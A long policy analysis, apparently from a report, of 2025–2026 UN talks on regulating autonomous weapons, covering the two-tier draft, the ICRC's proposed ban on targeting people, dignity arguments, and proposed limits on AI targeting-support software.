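The draft contained three prohibitions on use. The broadest covered autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. Another covered weapons whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires in the circumstances. The third forbade attacks on civilians and civilian objects. A further paragraph provided that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply, except for a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures.

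For all other autonomous weapons, the draft described context-appropriate human judgement and control as "needed" to ensure compliance with international law, and listed measures states "should" take to bring it about. A responsible chain of command would operate the weapon, and a human would assess the legal obligations. The people responsible would have to be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake on its own.

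These four limits are the most practical part of the second tier. For the drone over the forest, they might restrict it to howitzers, 40 minutes of flight, four square kilometres and one strike. Each limit reduces a different risk. For instance, a short flight gives civilians less time to arrive after the commander's last check, and a cap of one strike stops a software fault from causing repeated strikes along a column of vehicles. The draft contained no figures, and it would be hard to write any that suited both a forest and the open sea. A commander would still have to set figures before each mission, and an investigator could later ask why the commander had allowed six hours rather than one.

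Two other measures would have constrained designers. The first was that a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. The French committee regards a very similar ability as the mark of full autonomy. The second was that people should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it should destroy or disable itself. Another recommendation was to restrict use to "military objects". Read literally, this would bar autonomous weapons from attacking soldiers, but the phrase may simply mean "military objectives", a term that in practice includes enemy combatants.

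### What changed before September

The chair circulated further drafts in June and July, and another on 3 September, the second-to-last day of the talks, according to the document list from UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. The group officially adopted its report, numbered CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on Friday 4 September, but it finished early on Saturday, having "stopped the clock". The table compares the main points. Its September entries are based on delegates' accounts and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

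| Point | Draft of 18 December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons nobody can use lawfully | Use "prohibited in all circumstances" | Restrictions remain, in diluted wording according to Brazil |
| Effects nobody can anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Prohibition missing, according to Brazil |
| Manufacture, stockpiling and transfer | States "shall refrain" | No such paragraph |
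| Human judgement and control | "Needed" for compliance with international law, especially humanitarian law | Required for compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict |
| Legal reviews of weapons | "Should" | "Must", within each state's own obligations |
| Design and development | States "must" take the rules into account | No reference |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" | No reference |

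Removing the paragraph on manufacture matters most for a ban. The chair explained his decision to the group on 3 September (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implied treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken obligations that states already had. He therefore removed the paragraph and left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil said they regretted this. At the preparatory meeting the following week, Austria's delegate complained more generally that "a few delegations" had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute to a text that the group had worked on for three years.

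Some complaints about the final week overstate what the group lost. The GGE on LAWS draft of December did not mention reliability, predictability or traceability and relied on the duty to anticipate a weapon's effects, although Brazil's delegate told the preparatory meeting that all three terms had appeared in every earlier version. The terms returned during 2026 and were dropped in September, along with explainability. In the United Nations transcript, one delegate made a reasonable argument for caution about the terms, pointing out that they have separate technical meanings and that what matters is whether a system is predictable and explainable enough to inform the user's judgement. The group could have written that standard into the report, but the report mentions neither predictability nor explainability.

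The December draft used "must" sparingly, mainly in the paragraphs on accountability, under which states must ensure that individuals remain answerable, suppress violations and maintain ways to investigate incidents. It used "should" for testing, training, understandable screens and action against automation bias. In the final text, Turkey's delegate counted at least six paragraphs with "must". Judging by their order, these appear to cover the prohibitions, the control requirement, accountability and legal reviews. The final text therefore has firmer verbs in places, though its content is thinner. The firmer verbs don't create obligations by themselves, because the report is not a treaty, as France's delegate reminded the group.

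The wording of the control requirement also changed, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that "such control is exercised by humans". Italy's delegate added that people may exercise it "directly or indirectly". Italy's reading allows for the French and German view that design choices count as control, but it would also allow a government to count very little else.

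Human Rights Watch also criticises the narrower legal standard. The December draft measured control against all of international law, while the September report, as Human Rights Watch reads it, measures control only against humanitarian law. European states remain bound by the European Convention on Human Rights whatever the report contains. But if a treaty later copies the report's wording, its rules on control will give less support to human rights arguments.

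Delegates disagreed about whether the report kept the two tiers. France's delegate said that it confirmed the "double approach" of prohibitions and regulations, and Spain's delegate agreed, but Cuba's delegate regretted that the approach was missing. France and Spain are right about the structure, since the report still treats unlawful weapons separately from the rest. Cuba's complaint has some basis in the content of the first tier, which no longer includes the ban on manufacture or, by Brazil's account, the rule on unpredictable effects.

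### Whether the ban adds anything

The main objection to the two-tier approach is that its first tier is circular. A weapon that nobody can use in compliance with humanitarian law is already unlawful to use, so a treaty banning it would change nothing. The ban might also cover no weapons. Almost any drone can be used lawfully somewhere, even if only against a warship far from land, and no government will admit that it owns one that cannot. The French and German test of human control has the same weakness, because a government can nearly always point to somebody who launched the weapon or to some limit in its software.

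This objection is correct about a ban that covers only use and defines the forbidden weapons only by their illegality. The best answer is that a ban can cover more than use. Existing law obliges parties to Additional Protocol I to review a weapon, but it does not expressly forbid them to build, store or sell one that fails. After the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war, for example, states went on producing them for decades. Only the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 obliged its parties to stop making them and to destroy their stocks, under inspection. The paragraph removed on 3 September would have taken a similar step for autonomous weapons, without the inspections. The objection is therefore considerably stronger against the September report than against the December draft.

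A specific ban can also settle an argument about what a general rule means. Before 1995, governments disagreed on whether lasers designed to blind soldiers broke the rule against unnecessary suffering. A protocol to the Conventional Weapons Convention then banned these lasers by name, before any army had used them widely, and the disagreement stopped mattering for the states that joined. For autonomous weapons, the UN's disarmament research institute finds no international agreement yet on prohibited uses or on shared measures to ensure compliance (UNIDIR, 2026). It wrote battlefield scenarios so that governments could at least compare how they would apply the law to the same case.

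The protocol on lasers worked because it described the weapon by a physical feature, which an inspector or a court can check. The phrase "incapable of being used in compliance with IHL" instead describes a legal conclusion. The two-tier approach would improve a good deal if the limit on weapons that can change their own mission parameters moved from the second tier to the first. Engineers can test whether software can do this, and France already objects to such weapons in principle.

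The objection that this approach repeats existing law is much weaker against the second tier, the regulations. Humanitarian law requires a commander to take feasible precautions, but it does not explicitly limit how long a weapon may search or how often it may strike. The United States argued in 2025 that human control was a new term and not a requirement of humanitarian law, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Austria answered that states may develop the law by treaty. If the American reading is right, a binding duty of human control would add to existing law. A government can consistently argue that the ban adds nothing and the regulations are unwise, but it can't dismiss the whole approach as a repetition of existing law.

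US delegates had a better argument against the phrase "human control". They said that states understand it and related terms differently, and that combining the terms in a single standard would leave more room for different interpretations. They wanted detailed measures instead. France, Germany and the United Kingdom disagree over what counts as control, which supports the American argument. A treaty built around the four limits on targets, time, area and engagements would meet much of this criticism, because those limits are the kind of detailed measure the delegates wanted.

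### The November 2026 conference

The expert group asked the convention's Seventh Review Conference to endorse its report and decide what to do next. Review conferences meet about every five years, and all 128 parties have to agree. Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had circulated a paper of options ranging from further discussion to negotiations. Brazil's delegate rejected further discussion in advance, and Panama's delegate doubted the value of repeating ten years of debate. If the group's mandate was simply renewed, Panama wanted it to meet for no more than five days because Geneva's disarmament calendar was busy.

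According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which cites a Guardian report, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding treaty negotiated within one year. Switzerland also wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments. India preferred to continue structured deliberations, in which states would also compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. China had asked in September for a "mutually acceptable" mandate without taking a position on its content.

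Support for negotiations was broad by then. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, a majority of the states with a say in the decision. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the figure at 98. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because Jurist describes the 98 as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Because decisions required consensus, this support was not enough to overcome American and Russian opposition. Russia also raised procedural objections.

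The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November. It instructed the expert group "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument during 2027 and 2028. The group will then recommend whether this should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Guardian reported a collapse, while AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), published in The New Indian Express, reported progress towards an agreement. Both descriptions are defensible. States agreed for the first time to draft the instrument itself, as the previous mandate had asked only for "elements of an instrument". But those that oppose binding rules can still block them at the end of 2028, and by then other delegations may have weakened the text to keep them in the negotiations.

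European governments that want a treaty could instead negotiate one outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A majority could then agree on stricter rules, though without the United States or Russia. But Germany's delegate told the September meeting that the convention was the right place for the issue, and South Africa and South Korea warned against splitting the work between forums. For the next two years, the two-tier approach will therefore probably remain within a process that any party can block.

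Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots objected in particular that the decision delays a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people. Neither France nor Germany had included such a ban in the first tier.

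## The view that machines must never select people as targets

Under the Geneva drafts, an army could use an autonomous weapon to find and attack soldiers as long as it could do so within humanitarian law. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want a treaty to forbid this, however accurate the software becomes. Under such a treaty, a drone could still search a forest for howitzers, but not for infantry. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross", according to Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024).

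### The two rules the ICRC proposes

In its working paper of August 2026, the ICRC gave the expert group exact wording for two additions. The first would prohibit states from developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or any whose target profile (the pattern the software looks for) represents a person in some other way. Because the ban would cover weapons "designed or used" in this way, a state could not buy an anti-tank drone and then load it with a profile for infantry.

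The second addition would restrict all other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an object can become a military target through its nature, location, purpose or use. A howitzer, a tank or a military radar is military by nature and stays so for as long as it works. A civilian bus becomes a target through its use if it carries troops, and the ICRC worries that it may go back to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. According to the ICRC, earlier versions of the text, including the December 2025 version, contained this restriction, but the draft report of July 2026 did not.

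In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, an advocacy paper of June 2026, the ICRC asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target humans directly, and to restrict the rest. A frigate's guns could still fire automatically at missiles. A pilot could still mark a soldier on the screen and let the software finish the flight, because a person has chosen the target. The ban would also not cover software like Lavender, which proposes people as targets for an officer to approve.

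These rules would do little to protect the crew of a howitzer. A drone that recognises the gun by its shape will usually kill some of the crew, and the ban allows this because its target profile represents a gun. The ban therefore protects soldiers on foot better than soldiers in or beside their equipment.

The ICRC has good practical reasons for drawing the line at people. A howitzer can be recognised by its appearance, but a person's legal status depends on what that person is doing and can change in seconds. A wounded soldier lying on the ground may look much like one taking aim, yet the law protects the wounded soldier. It also protects anyone who surrenders and forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut signalled his surrender to a Ukrainian drone, and its operators dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone. An autonomous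 drone would have needed to recognise his gestures as surrender.

The ICRC adds that police forces, armed groups and criminals might acquire such weapons, although human rights law lets police use lethal force only as a last resort.

These reasons depend partly on the state of the technology. Software may learn to recognise raised hands, and the ICRC claims only that it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" without a significant risk of violations. A fenced border strip with warning signs might be a situation without that risk. Article 36, the group that coined "meaningful human control", told Belgian members of parliament that most states would find the line easy to draw. It said in *Leadership at the Belgian parliament on regulating autonomous weapons* that few automatic anti-personnel systems were in use, and that states with sentry guns that could fire at people automatically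 had chosen not to use them that way. This may soon change. Stop Killer Robots reports in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that armies are already deploying autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

### What Austria, Belgium and Ireland ask for

Pressing for a binding treaty, as Austria, Belgium and Ireland do, is not the same as endorsing the ICRC's ban.

Austria comes closest to this view. Its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people in a way that "violates the dignity and worth of the human person" and offends against humanity or the public conscience. This amounts to the ICRC's proposed ban if selecting a person by machine always violates dignity, but would leave some autonomous anti-personnel weapons lawful if it does so only in some circumstances.

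Austrian diplomats have not settled which reading is right. At UN consultations in New York in May 2025, Austria repeated the sentence and insisted that machines must not take decisions over life and death (Austria, 2025). But it also asked states to discuss "the rules and limits that need to be established" for anti-personnel systems, which suggests that it did not want to ban them all. In April 2026, Alexander Kmentt, Austria's ambassador in Geneva, said he hoped the expert group's text would become the basis for negotiations. In the same remarks, he listed subjects that the Geneva talks had neglected, including proliferation and human rights, but did not mention an anti-personnel ban (Kmentt, 2026, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*).

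Ireland's stated test is human control. The government told parliament in December 2023 that nobody must develop, deploy or use systems that "do not incorporate human control" (Oireachtas, 2023). In a November 2025 working paper, Ireland called for binding rules that include "the prohibition of certain systems" (Ireland, 2025). A witness, Docherty, urged an Irish parliamentary committee to support a ban on weapons that target people (Irish Examiner, *International treaty to curb military use of AI 'urgent and essential'*), but this was advice to Ireland, not its policy.

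In 2023, Belgium and Ireland joined Austria in tabling the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. All three also signed Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which declared the Geneva text ready for negotiation. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* points out that this text did not prohibit anti-personnel systems. The signatories may intend to add a prohibition later, as Stop Killer Robots does, but signing did not commit them to it.

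### The argument from dignity

The ICRC's practical case would weaken if software became good at recognising surrender. The argument from dignity would not. Its best-known version comes from Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who served as the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Heyns, in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, separates the question "can they do it?" from "should they do it?". For the second question, he assumes that the weapon hits only people whom humanitarian law allows it to kill. His argument runs as follows:

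1. The right to life forbids arbitrary killing, even in war. Killing is arbitrary unless a human being has considered whether force is really necessary.
2. Nobody can delegate this duty to a machine. Heyns takes this premise from the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argued in *Human rights, automation, and the dehumanization of lethal decision-making* (2012) that individuals and states have a duty not to hand an automated process the authority to initiate lethal force. Commanders may kill only after deliberating, so they have no power to kill without deliberation that they could pass on.
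3. Whoever programs or launches an autonomous weapon decides in advance about hypothetical people. Heyns compares this to a mandatory death penalty, which human rights bodies reject because the legislature has sentenced people whose cases no judge has weighed.
4. A soldier who may lawfully be killed still has a right to dignity, which means treatment as an irreplaceable individual and not as an object.
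5. A machine can't understand what a life is worth. Its target is one more match for a pattern, with no human on the other side to whom he or she could appeal.

Heyns concludes that fully autonomous killing violates the right to life and the right to dignity, even if it is more accurate than killing by soldiers. Human Rights Watch similarly objects to algorithms that "reduce people to data points". Courts have had to answer the separate question of whether constitutional law requires an army to respect dignity.

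Heyns's argument supports a limit on full autonomy better than it supports the ICRC's line between people and equipment. He accepts autonomous weapons under meaningful human control and requires deliberation only "somewhere in the decision-making loop", not before every shot. If a commander watched an enemy trench all morning and then released a drone to attack the soldiers in it for the next ten minutes, Heyns might accept the attack, but the ICRC's rule would forbid it. Heyns also thinks that people whom a machine kills incidentally suffer the same indignity as those it targets, so a howitzer's crew killed in an attack on the gun would have as strong a complaint as infantry targeted directly.

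### Shells, the dead and the choice not to fire

An artillery crew may fire at coordinates 20 kilometres away without knowing which individuals are there. If dignity required somebody to consider each person before killing them, most artillery fire since 1914 would have violated it, and few supporters of the ban believe that. The law professors Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky want human control but take this difficulty seriously. In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), they write that when programmers enable a lawful attack on a legitimate target, it is unclear how the programmers' decision differs morally from that of a soldier on the battlefield.

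One answer is that artillery gunners at least choose a place and a moment, with some information about who is there, while nobody chooses the soldier whom a searching drone finds. This difference is real, but it is one of degree. By the end of a two-hour barrage on a forest, the gunners may know less about who is there than a commander who has just sent a drone to search it for ten minutes.

A second objection is that the dead are no better off if a human, rather than a machine, chose to kill them. Heyns replies that the prospect of being killed by a machine's decision matters to people while they are alive, because it takes away any hope of mercy, and that the way a life ends affects its meaning. The point about mercy is plausible for a soldier who can see a drone hovering overhead, but less so for one under shellfire, who already has little hope of mercy. The objection is strongest if machines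 would kill fewer civilians. Heyns would keep the prohibition even then, which is hard to defend to the family of a civilian whom a more accurate weapon would have spared.

The objection does not address the effect on those who do the killing. Heyns thinks they lose dignity too, because they stop making moral choices about force used in their name. *Crimes of dispassion* similarly describes how autonomous weapons dehumanise their users as well as their targets, and how routine and official authorisation then erode moral restraint further.

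Others emphasise compassion, which a soldier may feel and a machine can't. But soldiers also kill out of fear, anger and cruelty. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, whom Shany and Shereshevsky cite, argues that anyone who counts the enemies soldiers spare out of pity must also count the civilians they kill on purpose.

Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid this problem by basing their case on soldiers' freedom to choose not to kill. They take an example from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, which the philosopher Michael Walzer made famous. Orwell had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier who was running half-dressed along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands, but did not feel like doing it. Humanitarian law would have allowed him to shoot, but it never obliges soldiers to kill legitimate targets. On this account, an autonomous weapon attacks everyone the law permits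 it to kill. Replacing soldiers with such weapons could therefore make war much deadlier without breaking the law.

This is a better argument than the one from compassion because it holds even if the machine obeys the law perfectly and soldiers are no kinder than average. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that other considerations could outweigh the value of choice, particularly if autonomous weapons dramatically reduced suffering. They also accept that a machine built to show restraint would weaken their case, although they see few signs that states plan to build one.

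Shany and Shereshevsky's argument also fits some weapons better than others. Orwell could see that the man he spared was holding up his trousers, and a drone pilot can often see as much on a screen, so autonomy would remove an opportunity to hold back. A howitzer crew rarely has that opportunity. A commander can also limit an autonomous weapon to less force than the law permits by capping the number of strikes. Shany and Shereshevsky ask for an operator who can intervene during the engagement, which is a requirement of control and not a ban on a class of target.

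### The Martens clause and public opinion

Austria's reference to "the dictates of public conscience" comes from the Martens clause. The Russian delegate Fyodor Martens proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, when governments could not agree on the status of civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. Article 1 of Additional Protocol I repeats the clause, under which civilians and combatants remain protected by custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience in cases that treaties do not cover.

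Lawyers disagree about how much the Martens clause adds to treaty law. At the least, it means that a weapon is not lawful merely because no treaty mentions it. Some lawyers go further and use the clause's references to humanity and public conscience to interpret unclear rules or fill gaps. On the broadest reading, a weapon that offends the public conscience is unlawful even without a treaty. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said the clause had been effective in addressing the rapid evolution of military technology, but did not derive a complete ban on nuclear weapons from it.

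Shany and Shereshevsky think the Martens clause could help fill the gap on human control, but they also describe how important states and commentators largely rejected a similar argument from the ICRC. Its 2009 guidance used the principles of humanity and military necessity to argue that soldiers must use the least harmful means even against legitimate targets. For now, the clause supports negotiating an anti-personnel ban more strongly than it supports the claim that one already exists.

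If public conscience means roughly what the public thinks, surveys can test the appeal to it. *Die Einschläge kommen näher* (Masuhr and Schaal, 2026), published in August 2026 for the German Institute for Defence and Strategic Studies (GIDS) in Hamburg, reports one such survey. Masuhr and Schaal both work at the armed forces' university there. The polling firm Civey questioned a weighted national sample of 2,500 adults online between August and December 2025, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points.

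When asked about AI in autonomous weapons "such as drones", 41% of respondents were against and 27% in favour. When the question referred explicitly to autonomous decisions to kill, roughly half were against and a sixth in favour. Some 87% wanted humans to keep control of AI systems, but only a quarter wanted Germany to ban AI in weapons altogether. 76% agreed that protecting soldiers' lives should take priority over concerns about autonomous systems, and 4% disagreed.

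Campaigners can fairly point out that opposition grows once a question mentions killing. But opposition from about half of respondents is a weak basis for a "dictate", and the large majority in favour of protecting soldiers could be an argument for more autonomy at the front. Masuhr and Schaal note that people may mean different things by human control. The reported questions also did not distinguish between a machine selecting a soldier and one selecting a tank. Destroying a tank usually kills people too, so people who oppose lethal decisions by machines do not necessarily support the ICRC's line.

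Two other German polls that Masuhr and Schaal cite had similar results. In an October 2025 poll for the inspection association TÜV, 81% wanted a human to have clear final responsibility, while 41% found partly autonomous systems acceptable. In a February 2026 Politico poll that presented the choice as a trade-off between transparency and speed, 47% preferred human decisions and 33% favoured AI systems. The German public clearly wants human control, but these polls do not show that its conscience demands an absolute ban on machines selecting people as targets.

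### The anti-personnel mine ban

Supporters of an absolute rule have a precedent in the 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines. Canada launched the process, but European states contributed much to it. Belgium had passed the first national ban in 1995, Austria drafted the treaty and Norway hosted the final negotiations. The convention defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode through "the presence, proximity or contact of a person", and the ICRC now wants to apply that wording to autonomous weapons.

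The two rules also have similar exceptions. The convention does not cover mines designed for vehicles, or mines that a soldier sets off by remote control after seeing who is there. Similarly, the ICRC's ban would not cover a drone whose pilot has chosen the target. Both rules forbid weapons that a person's body activates, regardless of who that person is.

The comparison between autonomous weapons and anti-personnel mines has limits. A camera with good software can sometimes tell a child from a soldier, which a mine's pressure plate cannot do. A buried mine may also kill decades after a war, whereas a drone's battery lasts minutes or hours. The negotiators of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty had years of hospital records on mine injuries, but no comparable record exists for autonomous weapons. Advocates of a ban reply that such a record could be compiled only after the weapons had caused casualties.

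Some members left the convention when they felt threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, gave notice in the summer of 2025 and were out by February 2026. In October, Austria (2025) warned the General Assembly that legal norms built up over 80 years were at risk of erosion. Around 160 states remain in the treaty. In December 2025, Austria welcomed the Marshall Islands and Tonga as the first new members in eight years.

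The ban on mines has greatly reduced their production and trade, so the withdrawals do not prove that it failed. They do suggest that states near a dangerous neighbour believe they can keep an absolute rule only in peacetime. An anti-personnel ban on autonomous weapons would require these five governments to give up drones that may distinguish between people better than the mines they have just allowed themselves to use again. Of the five, only Finland signed the joint statement of September 2025, which supported a text without such a ban.

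The drafters of a new treaty would also have to decide when a state may leave. Under the mine convention, a state that is at war when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine therefore could not withdraw, and in July 2025 it declared instead that it was suspending the treaty, although the convention does not provide for suspension. A similar clause in a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would keep the ban in force during war, when it matters most, but would give governments that fear an attack a reason to leave early or never to join.

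## The view that limits must also cover targeting software

Neither the Geneva drafts nor the ICRC's proposed ban would apply to software that proposes targets for a person to approve. Delta, Maven and Lavender all work this way, and such software probably contributes to far more strikes than autonomous weapons do. Several campaign groups therefore want states to stop using it for targeting until they agree on rules. States discussed military AI more broadly at a three-day UN meeting in June 2026, which the United States did not attend, according to Arms Control Today (2026).

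### One click apart

Suppose two command posts run the same recognition software on the same drone video, and it marks 1,000 objects a day as Russian howitzers. At the first post, the guns fire as soon as the software's score passes a threshold. At the second, an officer looks at each marked object and must click "approve" before the guns fire. If one in ten of the objects is a tractor or a wreck, the first post fires at 100 wrong targets a day. If the officer catches a fifth of the mistakes, the second post fires at 80.

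The Geneva characterisation covers the first post but not the second, although farmers nearby would hardly notice the difference between them. If the officer caught 95 of the 100 mistakes, the click would matter a great deal. The case for regulating both posts therefore depends on how well people check such markers in practice, which experiments on automation bias can help measure.

The American Patriot air defence system, which Germany and several other European states operate, has a manual mode and an "auto-fire" mode. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected. In auto-fire mode, the system engages the target independently. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, use the Patriot to question any fixed boundary between autonomous weapons and decision-support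 systems. They warn that decision-support software can become a de facto autonomous weapon if its operator passively approves whatever it recommends.

Because paragraph 25 depends on what a weapon can do, it would presumably cover a Patriot battery in either mode. But a manufacturer could leave out the automatic mode, and officers could then approve targets almost as quickly without any of the new rules applying. A treaty on autonomous weapons alone would give armies a reason to keep human approval but make it as fast as possible.

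States could try to close this gap by rewriting paragraph 25, but they might narrow it if they reopened it. The ICRC (2026) calls the paragraph "workable and principled" and asked states in August not to narrow it. Blanchard and Bruun add that a group set up for autonomous weapons would either deal with only the few programs closest to weapons or spread its time over everything from logistics to wargames. Separate talks could deal properly with data and privacy, but they would take time to set up and might produce rules that contradict those for autonomous weapons where the two kinds of system overlap.

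### Whether the software needs a weapon review

Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons and any new "means or method of warfare", but it does not define "means" or "method". Recognition software injures nobody by itself, so whether it needs a review depends on what those two terms mean.

Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, starts from a common definition of a means of warfare as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. On this definition, software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate needs no review. Lavender and Gospel, an Israeli system that proposes buildings as targets, do need one because both help people identify what to attack. For Buchan, it makes no difference that humans make the final decision. Ukraine's Avengers would also need a review. Delta is harder to classify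 because it is both a map and a targeting tool, so reviewers would probably have to examine its functions separately.

The ICRC reaches a similar conclusion. According to Blanchard and Bruun, it regards software built into a weapon platform as a means of warfare, and software that influences how forces use their weapons as a method of warfare. They add that states have not yet addressed the question systematically.

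The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so software counts only if it is an integral part of one. The Netherlands and Switzerland have said that a targeting sensor should be reviewed with a missile system if it is a critical component of that system. But a recognition program on a laptop that can send coordinates to any gun in range is not part of any particular weapon, so it could escape review under the American approach. European parties to the Protocol can't easily adopt that approach, because the text lists means and methods separately from weapons. Buchan's reading is better for them, although it is not settled practice. He also notes that the review must cover every rule of international law that binds the state, which for European states includes human rights law on personal data.

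A post on the ICRC's blog (2022) proposes reviewing all "technologies of warfare". This would prevent arguments about labels, but the phrase could cover so much ordinary military software that reviewers would have less time for the programs that find targets.

### Who decides, and what they have to know

Article 57 places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Suppose software finds and ranks 300 possible howitzers overnight, and an officer has time to review only the top 40. The officer decides on those 40, but whoever set the ranking determined which 260 go unreviewed. The person who chose the minimum score for marking an object as a possible howitzer also influenced how many of the 300 are really other objects, such as tractors.

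The words "plan or decide" are broad enough to cover a commander who lowers that score to give the guns more targets, as well as the officer. This is the sensible reading, because otherwise someone with great influence over the number of mistakes would have no duty to prevent them. The words are harder to apply to a company engineer who chose the default score two years earlier with no particular attack in mind.

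A commander must do everything feasible to verify a target, and so needs to know how far to trust the marker. The law does not require the commander to understand neural networks, any more than it requires an understanding of the physics of radar. But if the screen shows a howitzer with a score of 92%, the commander should know when the drone filmed it and how often markers with that score have been wrong in similar terrain and weather. The commander should also know whether a second marker comes from another source or from the same video, in which case it confirms nothing. Without such information, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the commander can't tell whether the software's picture of the battlefield is wrong, and so can't properly apply the law.

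The time available also affects what is feasible. Human Rights Watch argues that time pressure does not excuse a poor check if the army created that pressure by choosing faster software. The treaty does not say this expressly, but the argument is persuasive for a howitzer that is not firing and that the army could watch for another ten minutes. It is less persuasive if the gun is shelling a town. Many cases will fall in between, because the time pressure comes both from the army's wish for speed and from the enemy crew moving after every few shots.

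### Limits on time, volume, records and data

The broadest proposals would stop the use of targeting software for now. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots want an immediate moratorium on using AI as "the basis for targeting decisions", and Privacy International (2026) also calls for a moratorium. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by the campaign group Article 36, calls on states to halt target recommendations by AI, and then to agree rules that keep it from becoming the "primary basis" for decisions over life and death. Under a moratorium, Ukraine would have to switch off Avengers in the middle of a war, which its government is very unlikely to do, so narrower limits have a better chance of being adopted.

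| Limit | Who asks for it | How to check compliance | Military cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review of the software | ICRC, Buchan | Parliament or an inspector confirms that a review took place | Delay before first use and after major changes |
| A record of each approval | Human Rights Watch and Article 36, as "traceability" | Auditors compare the logs with the strikes | Some extra work per target, and logs that an enemy could steal |
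| Minimum time or staffing per target | Human Rights Watch in principle, without a figure | Time stamps and duty rosters | Slower fire at targets that move |
| A limit on daily volume | Human Rights Watch in principle, without a figure | A count of approvals per officer | Fewer strikes on the busiest days |
| No scoring of individuals from personal data | Article 36, Human Rights Watch and Privacy International in part | Inspection of data sources and contracts | Small against a regular army, large against fighters without uniforms |

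Human Rights Watch wants the speed and scale of these systems to stay within "the cognitive capacities of users". An inspector can't enforce that until someone specifies it in minutes per target. Delta's 2025 figure of roughly 2,000 verified targets a day allows a rough estimate of the staff needed. Checking each target for five minutes would take about 167 hours of work a day, or 21 officers on eight-hour shifts. Spending another 15 seconds per target to write down a reason would add about eight hours, or one more officer, and an army of Ukraine's size could supply all 22.

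A delay would hinder forces more, because another five minutes would at least double the Khartiia Corps' reported response time, and many howitzer crews would have left by then. A workable rule would need exceptions for missile defence and for strikes on guns that are already firing, but in an artillery war the exception for guns could cover a large share of all strikes.

A minimum time for checking each target already limits how many targets an army can check. Ten officers who work eight hours and spend five minutes on each target can check 960 a day, and an army that wants to check more has to train more officers. This limit is better than a fixed national cap, which would restrict the army most during an enemy offensive.

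An officer can also let five minutes pass without looking at the screen, and a written reason can become a stock phrase pasted in each time. Logs would help superiors notice this. If an officer has approved 4,000 markers and rejected none, a superior should ask why. Armies could also test officers the way airports test X-ray staff, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags. A supervisor could insert markers for known wrecks into an exercise and count how many the officer rejects.

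The proposals on personal data concern software like Lavender more than software like Avengers. Blanchard and Bruun describe how a system can mark a person as a possible target because data on their habits correlates with data on suspected fighters. A taxi driver who often visits the same addresses as a fighter might get a high score. Human Rights Watch would exclude data gathered in breach of human rights. Privacy International wants international rules to include explicit duties on privacy and personal data. The group Article 36 goes furthest, proposing that people have a right to refuse the use of their data in these systems.

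Such a right can't work for enemy soldiers, since no army will ask their permission to locate their phones. It makes more sense as a duty on phone companies and app developers not to pass on civilians' data. A complete ban on scoring people would do little to hinder uniformed armies fighting each other. Against an armed group that hides among civilians, however, phone records may be some of the best evidence an army has. A narrower rule, under which no score could be the only evidence against a person, would preserve some of that value, but investigators would need the records to enforce it.

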